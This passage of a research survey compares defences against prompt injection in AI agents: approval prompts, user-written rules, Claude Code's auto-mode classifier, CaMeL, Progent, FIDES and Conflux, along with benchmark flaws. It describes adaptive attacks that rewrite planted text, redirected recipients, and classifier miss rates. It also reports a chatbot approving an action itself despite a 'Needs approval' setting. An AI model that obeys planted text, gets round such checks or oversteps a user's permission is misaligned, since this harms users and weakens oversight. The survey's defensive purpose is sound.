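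*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work, so it should not be treated as a sign of what users want. The study recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that people don't have to treat every deletion as equally risky.

People can also look closely and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily spotted errors that made a test fail, but they often missed errors when the tests passed, and remained highly confident. A false address for Bob also causes no visible failure, because the email goes out normally and the assistant reports success.

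Better prompts do seem to help. Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one of four types of prompt. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
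| The values, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the summary shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether the summary helped more than the full log, since the adjusted difference between them ranged from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals with the summary to 4 points more. The volunteers also saw a harmful request half the time, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who might see one in a year. The software that produces the summaries must also detect the problem, and in a separate test it detected 89% of 120 violations.

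### Letting the user set rules in advance

People might make better decisions about permissions before a task starts than in the middle of it, when the task is on hold until they answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. There was no outside attacker.

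One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had already reviewed the actions and let eight run, and participants decided on the other ten. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

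| Measure | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unwanted actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unwanted actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions, mostly because they had postponed the decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every action in the private-information category was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything participants wanted, but 23 of the 35 participants chose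 "ask".

Participants also didn't reliably stick to their earlier preferences. Before the task, Yan had asked them about examples of such actions. Later, 56 unwanted actions that a participant had said the assistant should never take produced a prompt, and participants approved 24 of them.

The study didn't collect reasons, so it isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more of what they were asked about. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, though leaving them out gave a similar result. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable, but the difference from the model-review group was not after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money or data was at stake, and the categories were very broad. For instance, a rule against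 all spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user needed.

Narrower rules might work better, but software would have to determine which of thousands of tools each rule covers. Yan had a model assign real tools to categories from their descriptions. On a deliberately difficult set of 120 tools, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. An assistant might therefore still be able to delete things after its user chose "never delete".

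### Defaults from the maker or the employer

The assistant's maker can set the rules, and it knows far more about attacks than most users do. It sees incidents from many customers and can test a default before releasing it. Defaults also give some protection to users who never open the settings. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL and FIDES, as originally designed, both apply fixed policies to every user.

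A single default cannot suit everyone, because people legitimately want different things. Michael and Roesner give the example of a default that lets an assistant send passport details only to recognised airlines. This would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details. Only 6 of the 21 research systems they reviewed clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Makers also have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which benefits customers but also gives Anthropic a reason to favour the setting.

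An employer's administrator can add rules that reflect contracts, regulations and the value of particular files. Claude Code lets administrators choose a default mode for everyone, turn auto mode off, and add actions that it must refuse even when an employee asks for them. Parkinson and colleagues divide the job between an agent's owner, who limits what the agent can request, and the organisation's security staff, who forbid certain combinations outright.

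Administrators can't foresee every task, and most people don't have one at home. A rule that obstructs ordinary work also encourages people to find a way around it. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts had been leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. A mistake in a central setting can affect everyone at once. The healthcare company Garner Health, for example, turned on auto mode for all 550 employees through one managed setting.

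### Letting a model decide

A model can consider the details of each action, as a person would, without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. It handles an action as follows:

1. File reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. So do actions covered by the user's narrower "allow" rules, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit any code.
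2. For anything else, a separate model called a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Planted text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue with it.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again with more careful reasoning.
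4. If the classifier still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

Auto mode also has a detector, which adds a warning for the agent when incoming content looks suspicious. In March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates for the classifier:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
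| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send out data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, permission to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't obviously include overwriting its history.

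At the time, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, and said it might be a step backwards for anyone who reviewed each action carefully. In August it made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team plans, arguing that typical users don't review carefully. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. It missed 116, and the testers caught just 6 of those, so having them review everything the classifier allowed would have added very little.

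Results against prompt injection are harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode or any other added safeguards, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what a reviewing model can contribute. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had full access, and 5.8% of the time when a model reviewed its actions.

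In the errand with Bob, a classifier of this kind would receive the user's request and a call to send the document to some address, but not the notes. If the attacker's address looked ordinary, the classifier couldn't distinguish it from Bob's. This is a serious limitation, but Anthropic accepts it to keep planted text away from the classifier.

Users should also know when a model is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for a tool and found that it sometimes approved an action itself, in one case creating an email draft. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Codex had a separate switch for model review, which was off by default.

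### Predicting what the user would choose

The classifier in auto mode applies Anthropic's rules, with additions from users and administrators. A model could instead learn each person's preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with 205 people in the United States, recruited through the research site Prolific. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant, and each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a calendar, a bank or a travel service. They could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". Five questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this could happen.

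Participants overshared more often than they undershared. Nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15% of the requests they saw, and nobody made the right choice every time. When they mistakenly believed that data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. On average, they chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of financial ones.

Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict these decisions. It gives a language model the person's earlier answers and facts about them, such as their age and how much they trust AI. It adds recommendations based on the answers of people with similar preferences. The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. When it acted only on high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 26% of decisions and left the rest to the user.

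The program needs some history from each person to be useful. Without any, it was right 66.9% of the time. In the data used for this test, 69% of the answers were "always share", so a program that always shared would have done slightly better. One to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%.

Several features of the test make automation look easier than it would be. It used only "always" and "never" answers, although participants had chosen one of the "ask next time" options more than half the time. The program wrongly shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share. Errors were much more common for some kinds of data. For payment details, it got only 59% of decisions right, mostly because it refused to share details that the person would have shared. Accuracy here means agreement with the participant, so even a perfectly accurate program would overshare for someone who overshares.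 Wu and colleagues present the program as a first exploration and leave open how to protect it from attack.

### Saving prompts for the decisions that need them

In Yan's study, the reviewing model correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who then approved almost half of them. Automatically blocking every referred action would have prevented all seven, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 necessary actions, which the model had referred too. A sensible compromise would be to refuse automatically where the suggestion in the table above is "never", and ask the user where a legitimate task might require the action.

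Yan suggests an assistant could also learn narrower rules from repeated answers. If a user has approved several messages to the same colleague, the assistant could offer to stop asking about that colleague but keep asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel without requiring an answer.

It may help to ask users to approve a whole plan instead of single steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those plans were probably just bad, but the difference suggests that people engage more when a question is about their work. For Bob's errand, though, the plan would look right. The useful prompt comes later and, like PFI's alerts, shows the address and where it came from. A user who doesn't know Bob's address will still need to check it with Bob.

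## How far the test results can be trusted and compared

Many of these designs come with a reassuring zero. No attack succeeded against PFI, COBRA, or FIDES with its policies on, in their developers' own tests. Such a result means that nothing in one collection of attacks achieved its goal against an assistant built on particular models. The defence may deserve the credit, but there are other possible explanations:

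- The model may have resisted the attacks anyway. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran AgentDojo's standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Almost any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect.
- The model may not have been capable or active enough to carry out the attack. In a test by Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, no attack in the office workspace succeeded against a small Qwen model, with or without protection. In one case, the model read a planted instruction in a calendar entry and just told the user about the day's appointments.
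- The assistant may have done nothing useful. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of longer tasks, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks.

A result of zero successful attacks is most informative when the same attacks often succeed without the defence and the assistant can still do its job with the defence in place.

### How AgentDojo can mislead

AutoDojo replaces AgentDojo's standard attack, a fixed message, with attacks that adapt. A language model looks at a ranked list of earlier attempts, tries to work out why they failed, and writes a new one. Software then plants the new text and counts the user tasks in which the agent reads it and the attack succeeds. The attacker gets only six rounds for each goal and cannot see the defence's internal workings. With GPT-4o-mini as the target model, the adaptive attacks raised the success rate against PIGuard, a filter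 trained to detect injections, from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%.

These attacks worked best when the user's request left a lot open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups: requests that specify the action and every detail, requests that specify the action but leave details such as the payee to a file, and requests that leave even the action to outside text. With PIGuard on, 17.3% of attacks succeeded on fully specified tasks, compared with 54.2% when the action was open. If the user hasn't said what to do, a planted request can pass for ordinary data about the job. This difference doesn't show up in a single average. The errand for Bob belongs in the middle group, and Alice's to-do list belongs in the most open one.

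AgentDojo's simulated worlds are also small. A typical task takes three or four steps, with about 20 tools available, and the outside text rarely contains an instruction that the assistant ought to follow. A defence can therefore do well by ignoring every instruction in that text, but on a real checkout page the assistant might have to follow an instruction to log in first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, wrote 60 tasks that require the assistant to follow a helpful outside instruction and change its plan along the way. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring replanning. Costa and colleagues put about 20 of the same 97 in their similar "data-dependent" category, so researchers don't agree on what AgentDojo contains.

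Results also depend on which tools a test provides. AgentDojo has separate tools for actions such as reading mail and sending money, which suits designs that grant tools one at a time. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents a single tool that runs any shell command, so a list of permitted tools would be useless there.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring also makes mistakes. Costa and colleagues checked the attacks it had counted as successful and found three kinds that they thought shouldn't count:

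- In one Slack attack, the scoring checked only whether the assistant had tried to invite someone to the workspace. It counted a success even when the policy had blocked the invitation.
- Some actions were ones that the policy deliberately allowed, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants.
- Some attacks changed only the wording of an answer, for example by making the assistant praise a particular place to visit.

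These errors matter most when the true number is close to zero. AgentDojo recorded 14 successful attacks against a planner that never read any untrusted text, and Costa and colleagues reduced that count to zero. The same planner also got credit for tasks it couldn't have understood. It guessed which hotel had good reviews without seeing the reviews, and it passed one task by doing nothing when the user asked it to pay a bill like last month's.

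I would be a mistake to treat all three corrections alike, though.

A planted recommendation could harm a user by leading them to book a bad hotel, even if the assistant takes no wrong action. As Narisetty and colleagues note, CaMeL's designers also exclude attacks that affect only text. A design can therefore score zero for successful attacks while an attacker controls what the user reads about their own mail, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty summary.

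Even when success is carefully defined, two scoring methods can give different results for the same runs. Nguyen and colleagues scored their runs both with fixed checks on the state of the machine and with a language model that read the log. The average attack success rate was 15.4% by the fixed checks and 19.6% by the model.

Developers also sometimes set up a defence with knowledge of the test, as Costa and colleagues did with FIDES's labels and Alhindi with the seL4 agents' permissions. The scores then don't reflect the mistakes that people and models make when choosing settings.

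### Re-tests of designs that enforce rules outside the model

Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke most of the filters and trained models they tried, so it is natural to ask whether designs like Progent and CaMeL would fare any better. Several teams looked into this in 2026. Progent has had the most attention:

| Test of Progent | Model and tasks | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
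|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' own | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| AutoDojo, adaptive attacks | GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 52.4% and 7.7% | At most 7 points lower, across several models |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 24 AgentDojo tasks | 25.8% and 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1%, under attack |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o, 60 new tasks | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 6.7% |

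The attack success rate stayed below 8% every time, but the assistant lost anywhere from almost none to most of its usefulness. Li and colleagues found that with more tools to choose from, Progent's policy model had trouble setting the right permissions, and its mistakes built up until Progent blocked nearly every useful tool. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent protected by Progent did better on AgentDyn, completing 25% of the tasks, about half as many as the unprotected agent.

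Narisetty and colleagues also wrote an attack aimed at Progent's policy model. It presented the malicious action as a routine, already-approved step, and succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suspect that the softer wording made the assistant less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to Progent. Three repeat runs gave very similar figures, but they all used the same 24 tasks, so they don't show how Progent would do on others. The protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same approach, though they describe their result as preliminary.

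CaMeL has performed well on security but poorly on usefulness. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack doesn't help against a design that tracks where values come from, provided the design's policies are correct. In the designers' own test, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. But of the ten defences in the AutoDojo study, CaMeL lost the most utility on four of the five models.

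CaMeL failed completely on AgentDyn, where every task requires a change of plan that CaMeL's fixed programs can't make. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, although CaMeL is designed to ask about doubtful recipients. The result shows that CaMeL can't do this kind of task alone, but gives little evidence of how it would do with an attentive user.

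A design called DRIFT makes a plan in advance and uses a model to judge later changes to it. On AgentDyn, it completed 30% to 37% of tasks with three commercial models, the best result of any design that enforced rules outside the model. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against DRIFT more than twice as often as the standard attack, but still only 1.5% to 9.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues think a defence is easier to break if it depends on a model's judgement while the task is running. AgentDyn's lead author also led the work on DRIFT, so the teams aren't entirely neutral.

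### What a guarantee covers

A test measures what happened in some trials. A guarantee says that if certain assumptions hold, a certain kind of harm can't happen, and this includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It fails if an assumption is false, and it is irrelevant to harms it doesn't cover. Trained models and filters offer only measurements. The other designs offer guarantees that cover quite different things:

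- **Accounts, sandboxes and seL4**: The assistant can't reach anything outside its permissions. This assumes that the kernel or sandbox has no exploitable flaw and that someone has chosen the permissions well.
- **Progent**: No tool call runs unless the policy allows it. This is useful only if the policy is right, and a model writes it.
- **Dual-model isolation and CaMeL**: Outside text can't add a step to the plan. This assumes that the controller or interpreter works correctly and that the user's request is trustworthy, which it may not be if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. CaMeL's protection of values also needs correct tags and policies, and its designers showed that information can still leak, for example through an error that an attacker triggers.
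- **FIDES**: The assistant can't copy a secret to someone whose label doesn't permit it, and untrusted text can't trigger a consequential action, unless the policy makes an exception. This assumes correct labels. It also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it wouldn't cover the taxi app that Li, Mallick and colleagues used against IsolateGPT.

None of these guarantees that the user's task will get done. An assistant that refused every request would satisfy them all.

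### Conflux

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a paper from November 2026, propose a guarantee based on who has influenced an action. They call anyone who can supply information, whether a person or another agent, a principal. Conflux records the author of everything the model reads, and the resulting set of authors is the principal context. An action may go ahead only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take that action themselves. If C(a) is the set of principals who influenced action *a*, including those who supplied its important values, the rule is

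P(u, a) holds for every u ∈ C(a)

where P(u, a) means that the organisation's existing access rules allow person *u* to take action *a*.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in Ben's report. Conflux allows the update if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. If a stranger's document has also reached the model, Conflux blocks the update because the stranger lacks that permission, so it doesn't need to determine whether the document contains an attack.

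Reading something new can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of work matters. Suppose Ava may take one action and Ben another, and each action needs only that person's document. An agent that reads both documents first can't take either action. An agent can do both jobs if it reads Ava's document and acts on it before opening Ben's, then does Ben's job in a separate branch that Ava's document hasn't influenced.

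This suits an organisation that already keeps detailed access rules. On a personal computer, few of the people who write to the user have permission to act in the user's accounts, so a single email could block most actions. The guarantee doesn't cover the errand for Bob either, because it excludes messages. Conflux leaves messages to separate checks on who may see the information and who has consented.

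Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also argue that researchers should test the whole system as well as the model. An authorised colleague and an attacker could write documents with identical wording. A defence that relies only on the wording has to treat both documents the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. The record of who wrote each document is outside the model, so testing the model alone can't show whether the system uses that record correctly.

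Their testing tool, SLED, therefore leaves out the language model. It takes a simplified description of a defence, assumes the model might propose any action, and searches every possible sequence of actions up to a set length. It searched five small examples completely and found no violation. In a set of 20 tasks where the researchers had put a bug in the defence, it found the unsafe path in all five tasks that had one. Larger examples quickly become impractical to search. SLED finished searching only three of twelve simulated environments to a depth of three within a one-hour limit.

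A separate calculation shows how much depends on accurate records of authorship. It used 351 artificial cases, including 208 legitimate tasks and 48 cases in which an unsafe action was possible:

| Whose permissions the system checked | Legitimate tasks refused | Unsafe cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
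| Everyone who actually contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Real records are unlikely to be that accurate. For example, if Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document, Conflux has to record the attacker as an author too. An attacker who controls a mail gateway could also influence the agent by holding back one of two conflicting messages, and the authorship records wouldn't show it.

There is no evidence yet of how well Conflux works in practice. Its AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so they couldn't show whether it stops harmful actions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also make no claim about how many tasks an assistant could complete with it.

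### Comparing the designs

In the table below, "unmeasured" means neither the developers' tests nor the re-tests give a usable figure. "Gets through" and "stopped" describe what a design does when its settings are right. The last column assumes the attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes. Its entries are inferred from each design's rules rather than from a test.

| Design | New action | Changed argument | Corrupted summary | Secret sent through a permitted tool | Utility lost | Extra computing cost | Work for the user | Bob's document |
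|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model with filters | Usually stopped; none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Approve important actions | Goes to the attacker unless the model or user notices |
| Separate Windows account | Stopped if it needs anything outside the account | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through if the account can open the file | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Choose folders | Goes to the attacker |
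| Only the task's functions (seL4) | Stopped unless the task needs the same functions | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through if the task needs both the data and the tool | 10 points, possibly by chance | Unmeasured | Someone must grant the functions | Goes to the attacker |
| Permissions from the request (Progent) | Mostly stopped | Stopped if the policy fixes the value | Gets through | Stopped if the policy limits the recipient | From almost none to 47 points | About 15 times the model calls in one test | Approve new permissions | Depends on how the policy handles the missing address |
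| Dual-model isolation | Stopped | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through | Unmeasured for the original pattern | Unmeasured | Beware of text in answers | Goes to the attacker |
| CaMeL | Stopped | Stopped, or the user decides | Gets through | Stopped, apart from indirect leaks | 7 points on AgentDojo with o3; all tasks on AgentDyn | Almost 3 times the tokens | Approve doubtful recipients | The user decides |
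| FIDES | Stopped | Stopped if the policy checks the value | Gets through, but labelled untrusted | Stopped, apart from indirect leaks and policy exceptions | 34 points with GPT-4o, 23 with o1 | Unmeasured for tool calls | Approve what the policy blocks | Depends on the policy; goes to the attacker under the one tested |
| CaMeL-NOVA, using the screen | Stopped unless the plan already contains it | Gets through | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 43% of the tasks an unprotected agent had solved, even with five tries | 1.88 times the tokens | None in the tests | Goes to the attacker |
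| Conflux | Stopped if anyone who influenced it lacks permission | Stopped if its author lacks permission | Not covered | Not covered | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Not covered; separate checks decide |

The figures in different rows can't be used to rank the designs. Progent and FIDES are the closest to comparable, because their developers tested both with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. But in Progent's tests, every new permission was approved automatically, while in FIDES's tests, nobody was there to approve the actions it blocked. That difference alone could explain much of the gap in utility.

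Other comparisons are even less reliable. The seL4 figure comes from testing GPT-4o-mini on two of AgentDojo's four parts, with ideal permissions. CaMeL-NOVA's loss is measured as a share of the tasks an unprotected agent solved, while most other losses are in percentage points across all tasks. Anthropic's browser result comes from testing a much newer model against the company's own attacks.

The choice of model can affect test results more than the choice of defence. Across the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the average attack success rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. A defence that lets through 5% of attacks might therefore be a large improvement for one model and no improvement for another. Comparisons are more reliable when a study runs several defences on the same models, tasks and attacks. AutoDojo and AgentDyn do this, but neither includes FIDES, seL4 or a Windows account.
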